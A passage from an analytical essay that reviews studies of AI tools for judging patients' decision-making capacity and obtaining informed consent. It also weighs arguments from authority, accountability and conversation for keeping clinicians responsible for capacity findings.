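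Because the program had so few rules, it produced only a handful of distinct probabilities, so the researchers smoothed them with a second statistical model. They decided in advance that the program should flag no more than 15 per cent of patients, because wrongly casting doubt on someone's capacity can do harm. They then used about 60 per cent of the definite cases to choose the probability above which it would flag a patient, and settled on 0.635. That threshold flags 7,680 of the 51,195 patients, almost exactly 15 per cent, so it seems to reflect the limit on flags and not any estimate of how many patients lack capacity. A flag is a prompt for a clinician to look at the patient again, not a finding that she lacks capacity.

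The researchers tested the program on the remaining 284 definite cases:

| | Lacked capacity, according to the clinicians | Had capacity, according to the clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 37 | 7 |
| Not flagged | 97 | 143 |

The program flagged 37 of the 134 patients who lacked capacity, a sensitivity of 0.276, and correctly did not flag 143 of the 150 who had it, a specificity of 0.953. From these counts, the share of flags that were correct (the positive predictive value) was 0.841, which the paper misprints as "0.8.14". The counts also give an overall accuracy of 0.634, slightly higher than the 0.615 in the paper. Doctors also miss many patients who lack capacity, but they found 42 per cent of them in the studies that Barstow and colleagues cite, and those doctors could not leave out the hard cases.

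The program's area under the curve (AUC), a common measure of how well a program ranks patients, was 0.855. This means that if researchers pick one incapable and one capable patient at random, the program gives the incapable one the higher score about 86 times in 100. The program did much less well at estimating probabilities. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the right answer, was 0.237 before the smoothing and 0.224 after it. Lower is better, and answering "50 per cent" for every patient would score 0.25, so a clinician should not take "70 per cent likely to lack capacity" at face value.

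Even these results probably overstate the program's performance. The test left out every "uncertain" patient, and those are the patients with whom a doctor would most want help. The program was also tested against the judgments of clinicians who considered vital signs, triage urgency and the patient's complaint. Its rules use all three, so it may partly be repeating the clinicians' cues, as Sandlin and colleagues acknowledge. The overlap looks almost complete for the complaint, which counted as a sign of possible incapacity for 333 of the 335 patients whom the clinicians thought incapable, and for none of the 373 they thought capable. When the researchers removed the complaint rule, the AUC fell to 0.788.

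Nearly half of the patients in the test lacked capacity, which would be an unusually high proportion for an emergency department. If 100 of every 1,000 patients lacked capacity and the program made errors at the same rates, it would correctly flag about 28 of them and miss 72. It would also wrongly flag about 42 of the 900 patients who have capacity. Only 40 per cent of its flags would then be correct, compared with 84 per cent in the test, because patients with capacity would make up a larger share of the total.

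The error rates may not hold outside the test. If a proportion *p* of all the patients lacked capacity, the program would flag 0.276*p* + 0.047(1 − *p*) of them. It flagged 15 per cent, which gives a *p* of about 0.45. That seems too high for the older people who came to this department, since the usual estimate for medical inpatients is about 26 per cent. If the true figure were 10 per cent, the program should have flagged only about 7 per cent of patients. The most likely explanation is that it raises more false alarms among ordinary patients than it did among 150 clear-cut ones.

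Better data would not solve every problem, because the program gives each patient one score per visit, whereas capacity concerns a particular decision. Its rules don't refer to any decision, and nobody asks the patient anything. Sandlin and colleagues call what they measure "decisional vulnerability", present the work as a proof of concept, and want future studies to compare such programs with standardised bedside assessments.

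### Guardianship cases in Türkiye

Language models can work from much fuller descriptions than a triage record. Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment*, gave three of them written summaries of 234 adults whom Turkish courts had referred to a hospital for an opinion on guardianship. A specialist in forensic medicine, a psychiatrist and a neurologist had already assessed each person and made a joint recommendation to the court. The models had to choose among the same five options, with the relevant articles of the Turkish Civil Code in front of them. The table gives the share of cases in which each model matched the board:

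| The board's recommendation | Cases | Gemini 3 Pro | ChatGPT-5.2 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardianship because of mental illness or deficiency (Article 405) | 154 | 95.5% | 97.4% | 92.9% |
| Guardianship at the person's own request (Article 408) | 27 | 29.6% | 29.6% | 22.2% |
| A legal adviser (Article 429) | 18 | 77.8% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| No guardianship | 34 | 94.1% | 91.2% | 97.1% |

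The one remaining case fell under Article 406, which covers addiction and squandering money. Overall accuracy ranged from 79.5 per cent for Claude to 86.3 per cent for Gemini, and the differences between the models could be due to chance. A program that always answered "Article 405" would have scored 65.8 per cent. Kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, ranged from 0.60 to 0.73. When the researchers repeated the test a month later, the models gave the same answer as before in at least 94 per cent of cases.

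Article 408 is for people who cannot manage their affairs because of old age, disability or serious illness and who ask for a guardian themselves. The summaries left out whether the person had asked, because the hospital's records did not consistently include it. The models therefore lacked the fact that separates Article 408 from Article 405, and they mostly answered Article 405. The test was unfair in this respect, but the mistake would still be serious in practice, because it would replace help that a person requested with guardianship that a court imposes. This omission does not explain the results for Article 429, where ChatGPT and Claude each matched the board in only 3 of 18 cases.

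The models' explanations would have given readers little warning that a recommendation differed from the board's. Specialists rated 84 per cent of the explanations as adequate. A separate check flagged only 4 of the 702 outputs for recommending guardianship without a clear justification or without considering milder options, although the models disagreed with the board 59 times on the Article 408 cases alone.

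The models' task was also made much easier because Aydogan and colleagues removed the board's conclusions from the case summaries but kept the specialists' findings. In the paper's sample case, a 72-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease, the summary includes a psychiatrist's finding that her insight and judgement are impaired and a forensic examiner's finding that she had difficulty following the interview. Getting from such findings to the specialists' recommendation often takes little further inference. Of the 112 people with dementia, 102 came under Article 405, and a simple formula that used only dementia, age and a score for daily activities predicted that recommendation with an AUC of 0.87. The study does not show that a model could have examined the woman and made the findings itself.

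Other written cases contain too little information. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* put 44 invented cases to language models and a panel of physicians. In one, a 79-year-old man with chest pain and a history of heart attack refuses all help from an ambulance crew. He is distressed but not disoriented. The models and physicians were asked whether the crew should take him to hospital, yes or no. The answer depends largely on whether he understands that he may be having another heart attack, which the crew could find out only by asking him.

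Guardianship also concerns legal capacity rather than a single treatment decision. A board might well have recommended a guardian for C, the Broadmoor patient, but he had the capacity to refuse an amputation.

### What a transcript leaves out

A program that assessed patients on its own would probably have to work from a conversation. Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, tested ten language models on transcripts of three psychiatric interviews, in which the same simulated patient portrayed depression, mania and schizophrenia in turn. The models rated each of 100 symptoms as "absent", "present" or "not assessable". A group of 108 clinicians, most of them trainees, did the same after watching one or more of the interviews on video. Three senior psychiatrists supplied the reference answers.

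The best models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, were right about 72 per cent of the symptoms, and the clinicians averaged 68 per cent. Lenz and colleagues warn that the models' figure is optimistic, because the researchers tried ten models in several configurations and reported the best results. The models rated symptoms, which do not determine whether a patient has capacity.

Nine of the symptoms are ones an assessor has to see or hear, such as restlessness, perplexity and blunted emotion. GPT-5.1 answered "not assessable" for 63 per cent of these, which individual clinicians hardly ever did. In the schizophrenia interview, it got none of the nine right. "Not assessable" is at least safer than a guess. The clinicians tended to make the opposite mistake of judging a symptom present or absent when the interview had given them too little information.

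It is unclear how much this would matter for capacity. In the study by Cairns and colleagues, senior clinicians who only read transcripts of capacity interviews agreed with one another about as well as the interviewers did. A transcript may therefore contain most of what an assessor uses, if the interviewer asked the right questions. But it would not show that a patient looked bewildered while correctly reciting the risks, or whether she said "yes, I see" because she was following the explanation or because she had given up on it.

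A good total score can also hide mistakes on particular questions. In *A Cautious Integration With AI in the Clinic*, ChatGPT-4o scored the severity of depression from interview transcripts of ten simulated patients. Its totals were nearly as reliable as the experts' (0.97 against 0.99, where 1 is perfect), but the experts did significantly better on ten individual items. On a depression scale, scoring sleep a point too high can offset scoring another item a point too low. Errors cannot offset each other this way in a capacity assessment that requires all four abilities, because good understanding does not make up for a lack of appreciation.

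Lenz and colleagues' most encouraging result is about second opinions. They paired up the clinicians and found that the two in a pair disagreed on 35.5 per cent of their ratings. They then calculated how often different ways of settling these disagreements would have given the right answer. Choosing one of the two ratings at random was right less than half the time. GPT-5.1's answer was right 69 per cent of the time for depression, 71 per cent for mania and 52 per cent for schizophrenia, compared with 63, 68 and 59 per cent for a board-certified clinician's answer. The calculation was done afterwards and none of the clinicians saw the model's answers, so it does not show what they would have done with them.

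### Applying vague standards

Clinicians disagree about capacity partly because words such as "appreciate" and "weigh" are vague. Software might at least apply them consistently. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) studied consistency in a different kind of decision, about disability support in Poland. They gave seven language models and 35 experts (18 physicians and 17 psychologists) fictional descriptions of people with conditions such as autism, ADHD and dyslexia, and asked them to rate how well each person functioned from 1 to 5 and judge whether the person needed constant or long-term care because of a limited ability to live independently.

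The researchers found no significant relationship between ratings for functioning and the number of decisions to grant support, either among the experts or among the models. They call this inconsistency, since one would expect lower ratings to go with more support, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. The samples were small, and the analysis counted how often each rater granted support, so it may not show whether raters supported the people they had rated lowest. The models did well in that neither the order of the information nor an unhappy photograph changed their answers, but the same was true of the experts, and the changes may have been too subtle to matter.

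Physicians and psychologists rated people's functioning about equally, but the psychologists granted support in an average of 5.4 cases out of ten and the physicians in 3.7. In interviews, most physicians took "basic life needs" to mean activities such as eating, dressing and walking, whereas most psychologists included communication and relationships. The models mostly defined the phrase as the physicians did, and granted support about as often as they did. A program could apply a vague standard with perfect consistency and still favor one side in a dispute about values, without anyone having decided that it should. The same could happen with capacity if a model had learned a strict or lenient standard for how much a patient has to appreciate.

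Modest language from a model is also a weak safeguard. The models averaged 41 out of 45 on a questionnaire about willingness to admit error, and the experts averaged 29, but higher scores were not associated with more consistent decisions in either group.

### No trials at the bedside

All of these studies used old records, written summaries, simulated patients or invented cases. There appears to be no published trial in which clinicians used a program to help assess real patients' capacity and researchers tracked the outcomes, although one may be under way. In such a trial, independent assessors would need to interview both flagged and unflagged patients without seeing the program's score. Researchers would also need to count the patients assessed only because of a false alarm, since those patients would bear the side effects Mirza and Appel describe.

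Research on delirium is further ahead. Canadian Healthcare Technology's *AI-assisted trial to predict delirium launches* (2026) reports that 13 Ontario hospitals are starting a randomised trial, with about 15,000 patients, of software that predicts delirium so that staff can prevent it. Delirium can take away a patient's capacity for days. If the software works, more patients may stay able to decide for themselves without anyone having to estimate their capacity.

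## The argument that a person must make the judgement

The software is not yet good enough to judge capacity, but that justifies relying on clinicians only until it improves. People who think a clinician should make the judgement even then can offer four other reasons, which concern values, authority, accountability and conversation. These reasons draw on an old idea that working out what to do takes a different skill from working out what is true.

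### Practical judgement

Aristotle called this skill *phronesis*, usually translated as "practical wisdom". In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics* he contrasts it with scientific knowledge, which concerns things that could not be otherwise and that a teacher can prove to a pupil. Phronesis concerns action, and people always act in particular circumstances. He thinks a young person can therefore be a good mathematician but not yet practically wise, because she has not lived long enough to meet many particular cases. In Book II he compares conduct with medicine and navigation, where no set of rules covers everything and the person acting must consider what suits the occasion.

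Edmund Pellegrino and David Thomasma applied the idea to doctors in *The Virtues in Medical Practice* (1993), where they called phronesis medicine's indispensable virtue. They argued that a doctor needs it to get from general knowledge to the right thing to do for one patient. Aristotle might not have agreed, because he usually treated medicine as a craft with a fixed goal, and he remarks in Book III that a doctor deliberates only about how to heal, not whether to. That remark fits surgery better than judgements of capacity, since when a patient refuses an amputation, the dispute is about whether to heal her.

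A practical judgement is a judgement about what to do in a particular case, rather than a prediction of what is or will be true. Parsons draws a similar line between diagnosis and management. In diagnosis, an experienced doctor matches the patient to a remembered pattern of disease, and Parsons is not surprised that software does this well. In management, the doctor has to rank several reasonable options for that particular patient. Assessing capacity involves both kinds of work. The doctor has to establish facts, such as whether a patient can repeat the risks of surgery, and also make a practical judgement about whether she understands them well enough for her refusal to stand.

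None of this proves that only people can make practical judgements. Aristotle thought that practical wisdom came from experience, and a program trained on millions of cases has had a kind of experience.

### Deciding which reasons count

Banner (2012), in *Unreasonable reasons*, argues that capacity is not something an assessor can simply measure. She was writing about structured interviews and not about AI, but her argument applies to any tool that claims to measure capacity. It starts from the Mental Capacity Act's requirement that a patient be able to use or weigh information. Adapted to software, it runs as follows:

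1. A patient has capacity only if she can use or weigh the relevant information.
2. To tell whether she is using it, an assessor has to judge whether it affects her decision in the way it reasonably should.
3. No measurement can settle what is reasonable.
4. So a person has to make the judgement.

Banner illustrates the second premise with a man at traffic lights. Someone tells him that a lorry is speeding towards the crossing and ignoring the red lights. He seems to understand, but then steps in front of it. Even without knowing anything about his mental processes, anyone watching would conclude that he had not used the information, because a person who wanted to live would have stayed on the pavement.

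Banner intends the "should" in the second premise to be weak. It requires only that a patient's decision could reasonably follow from what she has heard, believes and values, not that she make the choice her doctor would make. But Banner doubts that anyone could turn even this into a set of criteria, and she gives examples involving beliefs, values and emotions.

One woman refused an emergency caesarean because she denied being pregnant. Another, who had two grown-up children, refused a hysterectomy because she believed she had none and wanted some. These cases suggest a rule that patients must believe the facts about their condition. But medical facts can be uncertain, patients may reasonably reject a psychiatric diagnosis, and a patient known as C kept his right to refuse amputation even though he wrongly believed he was a great doctor.

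Values are even harder to judge. A severely anorexic patient may understand that he could die without a feeding tube and still think dying matters less than staying thin. Banner finds no clear standard that would separate him from a religious believer who puts doctrine before survival. Emotions raise a similar problem. A woman with chronic depression can sensibly discuss an ovarian tumour that will probably kill her, yet not care whether it does.

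Most of these people would satisfy a rule that the patient's reasoning must be consistent. The rule would also conflict with a 1995 case in which a woman with borderline personality disorder explained very clearly why she refused to eat. The judge treated her acute self-analysis as a reason to doubt that she had made a true choice.

Courts and lawmakers have tried to keep such judgements out of the test. Hass (2022), in *Reasoning and reversibility in capacity law*, says a key aim of the law is to spare clinicians and judges from evaluating patients' reasons for refusing. In *Kings College NHS Foundation Trust v C and V*, reproduced by 39 Essex Chambers, the court warned that assessing the merits of a refusal of life-saving treatment risks "penalising individuality and demanding conformity". The danger is real, but assessors still have to evaluate some reasons, because they must decide which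 strange beliefs count as evidence of incapacity. Hass argues in *Reasonableness in Capacity Law* that the law has no principled standard for deciding this.

An advocate of software can accept all this and reply that people can write values down. A health service could consult patients and doctors and then publish a rule, such as "a false belief counts against capacity only if it comes from the illness and changes the decision". Anyone could read the rule and challenge it, and a program would apply it to every patient in the same way. Clinicians, by contrast, apply their own values, often without mentioning them, and two clinicians may treat the same refusal differently.

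This reply seriously weakens the fourth step. Someone would still have to interpret "comes from the illness" in cases that nobody foresaw when writing the rule, and the anorexic patient's values may be both a symptom and his own. But a language model can interpret vague words too. Its interpretation would still depend on somebody's values, so nobody could defend its output as a mere measurement. Banner's argument therefore gives people a good reason to choose the standard themselves, and to do so openly, but a weaker reason to insist that a person apply it in every case.

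### Who may take the decision away

A spectator at a tennis match may see better than the umpire and know that a ball was out, but his shouting "out" does not end the point. Knowing the answer is different from being entitled to give it. The argument from authority relies on this difference:

1. A finding of incapacity takes a decision away from a patient and lets someone else make it.
2. Only someone with the authority to do this may make the finding.
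3. Being accurate does not give a program that authority.
4. So an authorised person must make the finding.

However, authority can be given to things other than people. Wimbledon replaced its line judges with an electronic system in 2025, and players now have to accept its calls. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 similarly allows a computer to make decisions about benefits, provided that an official is responsible for operating it. Parliament could presumably pass a law letting a certified program make findings of capacity.

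Some doctors' representatives already talk about authority as something software can acquire. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* summarises non-binding guidance that the AMA, the largest association of American doctors, published in October 2026. The guidance's central principle is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence" and that authority may change as the evidence does.

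But the AMA's principle concerns what a system may do within medicine, not its authority over a patient. A surgeon earns the right to perform amputations through training and good results, but no amount of skill entitles her to amputate the leg of a capable woman who refuses. Likewise, a program with an excellent record might earn a place in the assessment without gaining the power to end a patient's control over her own body.

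So the third premise is true, and the objection shows only that legislators could supply what accuracy does not. They might have good reasons to hesitate. German law allows fully automated administrative decisions only where a statute permits them and an official would have no discretion or room for judgement. If Banner is right, a capacity finding would fail the second condition. The Mental Capacity Act protects a doctor only if he reasonably believes that the patient lacks capacity. That belief has to be his own, though he might base it partly on a program's output.

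### Someone to answer for the outcome

Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, physicians at the University of Virginia and Harvard, made the case from accountability in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026. They accept that AI can match or beat doctors at some tasks, including diagnosis from written cases. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) quotes their description of what remains for the clinician: "owning the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for the decision that follows". Their argument is roughly this:

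1. Doctors have to act without knowing what will happen, and someone must answer for the result.
2. A clinician can answer for a decision only if she has reasoned about it and has a stake in how it turns out.
3. Software has no stake in anything.
4. So a clinician must go on making the decision, however accurate the software becomes.

Parsons and Rodman's argument is about treatment decisions. Guidelines rest on trials, but many patients differ from the participants or want something the trials did not measure. A good doctor therefore often departs from the technically correct answer and is accountable for doing so. Parsons and Rodman also think that accountability changes how doctors decide. For example, a clinician who expects to see the patient again will consider which choices would preserve their relationship if things went badly.

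The argument extends easily to judgements of capacity. If surgeons amputate a woman's leg against her will because she was judged to lack capacity, she or her daughter will want a person to explain the decision.

Companies and hospitals could be held responsible instead of doctors, at least for some purposes. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the AMA voted in November 2026 to press for laws that would make vendors, manufacturers or distributors liable when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient. According to *An Expanded Framework for Governing Autonomous Clinical Systems*, an essay that argues for reserving some decisions to people, malpractice suits and disciplinary hearings serve to compensate patients, give doctors a reason to be careful and leave a record from which others can learn. A manufacturer can pay compensation, the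 threat of paying it can make the manufacturer careful, and a program's logs may be a better record than a doctor's memory.

A company would find it harder to explain a particular finding. It could tell the daughter how often its program is right, but not why it was right to override her mother. A clinician can explain that if she actually thought about the case. Parsons and Rodman insist on this condition, so their argument does not support a doctor who signs whatever the program recommends and takes the blame afterwards.

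Their second premise is too strong. Mr Justice Thorpe had nothing to gain or lose from C's survival, and that was a reason to trust him. He answered for his decision by publishing his reasons, which others could criticise. Having a stake might even make a capacity judgement worse, because a surgeon who expects to be blamed for a death could be too quick to decide that a patient who refuses surgery is incapable. The argument is stronger if it requires only that someone who considered the case can explain the finding and be made to reconsider it.

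### A conversation that can restore capacity

A thermometer does not cure a fever, but a good capacity assessment can sometimes give the patient the ability it is testing for. The last of the four arguments starts from this:

1. An assessor must try to help a patient decide before finding her incapable.
2. Helping her means finding out what she has misunderstood, explaining it differently and checking again.
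3. Only a person can hold that kind of conversation.
4. So a person must carry out the assessment.

Some evidence suggests that the conversation matters. MacIntyre and colleagues cite work identifying poor communication as one of the most common reasons patients are found to lack capacity. Doctors also tend to overestimate how much health information their patients can follow, especially Black patients. MacIntyre and colleagues worry that relying too much on technology would remove an essential personal element from the assessment.

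The third premise is the weak one. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports results for AMIE, a conversational system from Google, across 159 simulated consultations. Physicians rated how it elicited patients' complaints favourably 97 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for human doctors. For taking a medical history, the figures were 85 and 50 per cent. A program can also explain an operation repeatedly, at any hour, without being called away to other work.

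Some physicians still think there is a question that software cannot address. The Los Angeles Times article *The crucial medical question that AI can't ever answer* (2026) describes a retired teacher who arrived frightened because an online symptom checker had found a heart rhythm problem and favoured an invasive procedure. When doctors asked what mattered most, the teacher wanted to avoid a long recovery and stay well enough to visit grandchildren, and medication suited those goals better. The story is a good example of why someone should ask, but a chatbot can also ask "What matters most to you?", which the symptom checker failed to do.

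The evidence for conversational AI is also limited because AMIE's patients were simulated. A system that interviews them well may do much worse with a frightened woman drifting in and out of delirium. Sumant Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, distinguishes a better process from better care. In a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, an AI system improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed. By the same reasoning, a clearer explanation from a program would matter little here unless more patients became able to decide.

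Some patients will also not want to talk to a program. MacIntyre and colleagues point out that a person might be glad to have AI read her scan and still object to its being involved in a decision about life support. They knew of no method for obtaining patients' informed consent to AI in their treatment. A patient who declines to discuss her leg with a computer has given very little evidence that she cannot make decisions about the leg, so a hospital would need to offer her a person to talk to anyway.

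### If the model were more accurate than the clinician

MacIntyre and colleagues raise a problem with giving clinicians the last word. If a model proved consistently better than clinicians at judging capacity, a doctor who overruled it might resemble a trainee who ignores her supervisor, or a family doctor who ignores the radiologist's reading of an X-ray. Letting doctors overrule the model could then harm patients. They don't resolve the problem, but say that hospitals would need guidelines on when and how a physician may overrule the model.

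Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors are less cautious. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (JAMA, August 2026), they argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, adding a doctor to correct its mistakes will probably make the results worse. They cite experiments in medicine and other fields where this happened. Their essay covers tasks such as diagnosis and choosing tests, but does not list assessing capacity. Medical Economics notes that two of the four have a financial interest in the answer, because Neal Khosla runs an AI health company and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

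In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, said that physicians have to be in the loop "as it is today", and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. His remarks may fairly describe what patients want now, but they do not address the hypothetical case of a better model.

Overruling a model can do harm if the model is more accurate than the clinician. Suppose a model judges 1,000 patients and is wrong about 50, a clinician is wrong about 200 of the same patients, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about 230 patients, and the model will be right about 190 of those. If the clinician's view always prevails, the number of mistakes rises from 50 to 200.

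But suppose she overrules the model only 30 times, when she has information that the model lacks (such as that the patient's hearing aid was switched off), and is right 20 of those times. She corrects 20 mistakes and adds 10, so the total falls to 40. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, overruling the model helps whenever she is right in more than half of the cases where she does it. She can meet this condition even if the model is far more accurate than she is overall.

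Without an independent check on capacity, "more accurate" would probably mean that the model agreed with a careful panel of experts more often than an ordinary ward doctor did. On a factual point, such as whether a patient believes that her foot is infected, the model could be right and the doctor wrong. But on how much appreciation is enough, matching the panel means applying the panel's standard, and a doctor who overrules the model may be rejecting that standard rather than misjudging the patient. This part of Banner's argument holds even if the model is more accurate. It is only a weak justification for overruling the model, however, because if every doctor applied her own standard, patients would again get different answers from different doctors.

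The argument from authority doesn't depend on the model making mistakes, so it also holds if the model becomes more accurate. Better accuracy would give legislators a stronger reason to let software make the finding, but until they did, an authorised person would still have to make it. She could have the power to overrule the model and seldom use it. A hospital might reasonably expect her to explain why she departed from the model, as it would if she ignored the radiologist.

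If a model were more accurate than clinicians, the argument from accountability would hold only in part. Somebody would still have to explain the finding to the patient and her family. But Parsons and Rodman also suggest that clinicians weigh the options differently because they will have to answer for the result. If this is meant to improve their decisions, it is a claim about outcomes, and a more accurate model would be evidence against it. A doctor's willingness to answer for a mistake does not help a patient who dies because the doctor wrongly overruled the model.

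The argument from conversation depends most on what software can do now. If a program restored patients' decision-making capacity more often than clinicians did, the duty to help patients decide would become a reason to use the program. The argument would then apply only to patients who did not want to talk to the program.

A doctor can also overrule a model in two ways, with very different effects on the patient. If the model classifies Mrs Candura as incapable and her doctor disagrees, she keeps her decision, though she could die as a result if the model was right. If the model classifies her as capable and her doctor disagrees, she loses the decision, and the surgeons may operate. The arguments from authority and accountability are about taking a decision away from someone, so they support requiring a person's agreement before that happens. They do not support the doctor in the second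 case, where it would be strange to appeal to the importance of human judgement because the doctor is overruling the patient's decision about her own leg as well as a more accurate model.

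## Which parts of obtaining consent can be delegated to software

Most of obtaining consent is more routine than judging capacity. Someone has to write the form, explain the operation, answer questions, check that the patient has understood, notice if she seems pressured or confused, and accept her permission. Surgeons already delegate much of this. Typically the surgeon discusses the options with the patient until the patient decides in principle to go ahead. A junior doctor often goes through the details later and collects her signature, sometimes moments before the operation.

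In *Consent-GPT* (2023), Allen, Earp and colleagues consider giving that second conversation to a chatbot. Their imaginary patient, Jane, has three children and has chosen sterilisation after talking to her doctor. She gets a phone app that explains the operation and answers her questions at any hour in the weeks beforehand. The app sends a transcript to Jane and her doctor, who briefly confirms the information and her consent on the day of the operation. The surgeon deals with any worry the app cannot settle. The proposal covers only adults who have capacity and are acting voluntarily.

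The case for the app rests on how badly the present system works. In one survey that Allen, Earp and colleagues cite, nearly 90 per cent of 281 trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology had obtained consent for a procedure without knowing enough about its risks. In another, 73 per cent of Irish surgical interns had never obtained consent with a supervisor present. Allen, Earp and colleagues conclude that wherever a hospital may delegate consent to a junior doctor, a chatbot would probably do better, and that if evidence confirmed this, hospitals might be obliged to use one.

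This is a good argument against being content with the present system. But much of the app's advantage is that Jane has weeks to think instead of minutes, and a hospital could give her that time with a video, or by having the junior doctor phone her a week earlier.

### Drafting the form

Drafting is the easiest task to delegate, because a clinician can read the whole form before any patient sees it. Decker and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model-Based Chatbot vs Surgeon-Generated Informed Consent*, compared the two kinds of author when chatbots were new. They took descriptions of the risks, benefits and alternatives of six common operations, some by surgeons and some by ChatGPT-3.5, and scored them from 0 (wrong) to 3 (complete). The chatbot averaged 2.2 and the surgeons 1.6, though neither wrote simply enough for the average patient. (A later review prints the two scores the wrong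 way round.)

Chatbots can write more simply when asked. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 rewrote consent forms from 15 American medical centres and lowered the typical reading level from university level to that of a 14-year-old.

The usual readability formulas only count things like syllables and words per sentence, so "This operation is safe" gets an excellent score even though it describes no risks. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Surgical Consent Forms in Non-English Language* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o edited Korean consent forms for liver surgery. The sentences became shorter and easier to read, but specialists gave the descriptions of risk lower marks than before. A surgeon who approves such a form has to compare it with the original, because a missing risk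 is much harder to spot than a wrong one.

### Explaining the operation and answering questions

A chatbot composes its answers during the conversation, so nobody can approve them all in advance. Allen, Earp and colleagues accept that it may state falsehoods fluently. They reply that hospitals would test its accuracy first, that junior doctors make mistakes too, and that a transcript allows someone to find the errors afterwards, which is seldom possible with a conversation on a ward. The transcript is a real advantage, provided that somebody reads it before the operation. Their own sample conversation contains an omission that such a reader could catch. The printed explanation warns Jane about infection and bleeding but not about pain, which the chatbot mentions only after she complains that it had not told her.

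*Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which an older version of ChatGPT answered 139 questions about spinal surgery. Surgeons found nearly all the answers easy to understand, but 31 per cent were too general and 1.3 per cent contained serious medical errors. Newer models probably do better, but a patient who asks many questions needs every answer to be safe. At a serious error rate of 1.3 per cent, if errors were independent, about one in four patients who asked twenty questions would get at least one seriously wrong answer.

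A chatbot might also be better than a junior doctor at finding out which risks matter to a particular patient, which British law has required since *Montgomery*, because it has time to ask every patient about their work and hobbies. Koliou and colleagues warn, however, that the tool's role can expand without a deliberate decision. A hospital might start with an approved leaflet, then add a chatbot that answers questions about it, then let the chatbot report the patient's own chance of complications, and finally have it rank the treatment options. Each addition needs stronger evidence than the last. Koliou and colleagues would allow a chatbot to pass on a figure from a tested prediction model but never to generate its own.

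Few trials have measured what patients gain from using AI in the consent process. Dababneh and colleagues found 33 studies of AI in consent, but only five used it in a real or simulated consent conversation. In a Turkish trial from 2023, patients who could question GPT-3 about coronary angiography understood its risks significantly better than patients who only had the usual talk with a doctor, and the two groups were about equally satisfied. In a Canadian trial from 2024, doctors rated the understanding of men who had used ChatGPT before a vasectomy consultation at 8.8, compared with 6.7 for men who had not, and their consultations took 7.7 minutes instead of 10.6. The ratings were the doctors' impressions, and the doctors may have known who had used the chatbot.

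*ChatGPT's role in alleviating anxiety in total knee arthroplasty consent process* (Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot trial with patients awaiting a knee replacement. According to the systematic review *Artificial intelligence fails to outperform orthopaedic surgeons*, Gan and colleagues randomly assigned 60 patients to either an ordinary consent conversation with a surgeon or one in which ChatGPT answered their questions and the surgeon interpreted the answers. The ChatGPT group was less anxious afterwards (10.5 against 12.8 on a standard scale) and happier with the explanation. But the trial counted only patients who went through with the surgery. It would have left out anyone who learned more about knee replacements and decided against having one, though a researcher studying consent might count that decision as a success.

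AuntMinnieEurope's *ChatGPT-generated consent forms prove value* reports that patients who read ChatGPT's consent forms for two procedures scored about five percentage points higher on a knowledge test than patients who read the standard forms, who averaged 77.3 per cent. The difference was significant only when the researchers combined the results for both procedures (p = 0.04). Patients with less education gained the most, which is encouraging because forms written for graduates disadvantage them most.

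Two trials from 2026 are closer to the Consent-GPT proposal. The ASCO Post's *LLM-Based Preoperative Patient Communications Alleviate Anxiety, Physician Workload* reports that in a randomised trial in Shanghai, AI-assisted communication before prostate cancer surgery reduced patients' anxiety, improved their perception of their disease and reduced doctors' workload. *Conversational AI Establishes Patient Understanding Before Clinician Contact* (Ke, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes a randomised equivalence trial of a chatbot that informed patients about the risks of anaesthesia. Such trials test whether two methods work about equally well. Equal performance would be enough for a hospital if the chatbot also saved time.

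We can learn little from this about patients whose capacity is in doubt. FindATrial's *PEAR an AI chatbot to explain anaesthesia risks and consent* lists the entry rules for what appears to be the same Singapore trial. The trial excludes emergencies, the severely ill, people who cannot read, and anyone whose cognitive impairment or psychiatric condition may limit comprehension. Mrs Candura, who was sometimes confused about time, would probably not have qualified.

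The comparison groups are also rather easy to outperform. Koliou and colleagues cite a systematic review in which 11 of 13 interactive digital tools, mostly older than chatbots, improved patients' comprehension. Before a hospital buys a chatbot, it should find out whether the chatbot does better than one of these tools, since they cannot invent a risk.

### Whether patients accept it

In *Is Consent-GPT valid?*, Allen, Rodríguez Hannikainen and colleagues (2025) tested how 376 people in Britain would judge consent obtained by a chatbot. Everyone read the same GPT-4-generated transcript of a patient called Robin discussing gallbladder surgery. Some were told that Robin had been talking to the surgeon, and others that Robin had been talking to a junior doctor or to the chatbot, Consent-GPT.

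| Who they were told spoke to Robin | Agreed the consent was valid | Would have been satisfied | Support for suing over a risk nobody mentioned (median, 0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surgeon | 97.6% | 96.8% | 75 |
| A junior doctor | 96.2% | 93.1% | 71 |
| Consent-GPT | 87.6% | 59.5% | 81 |

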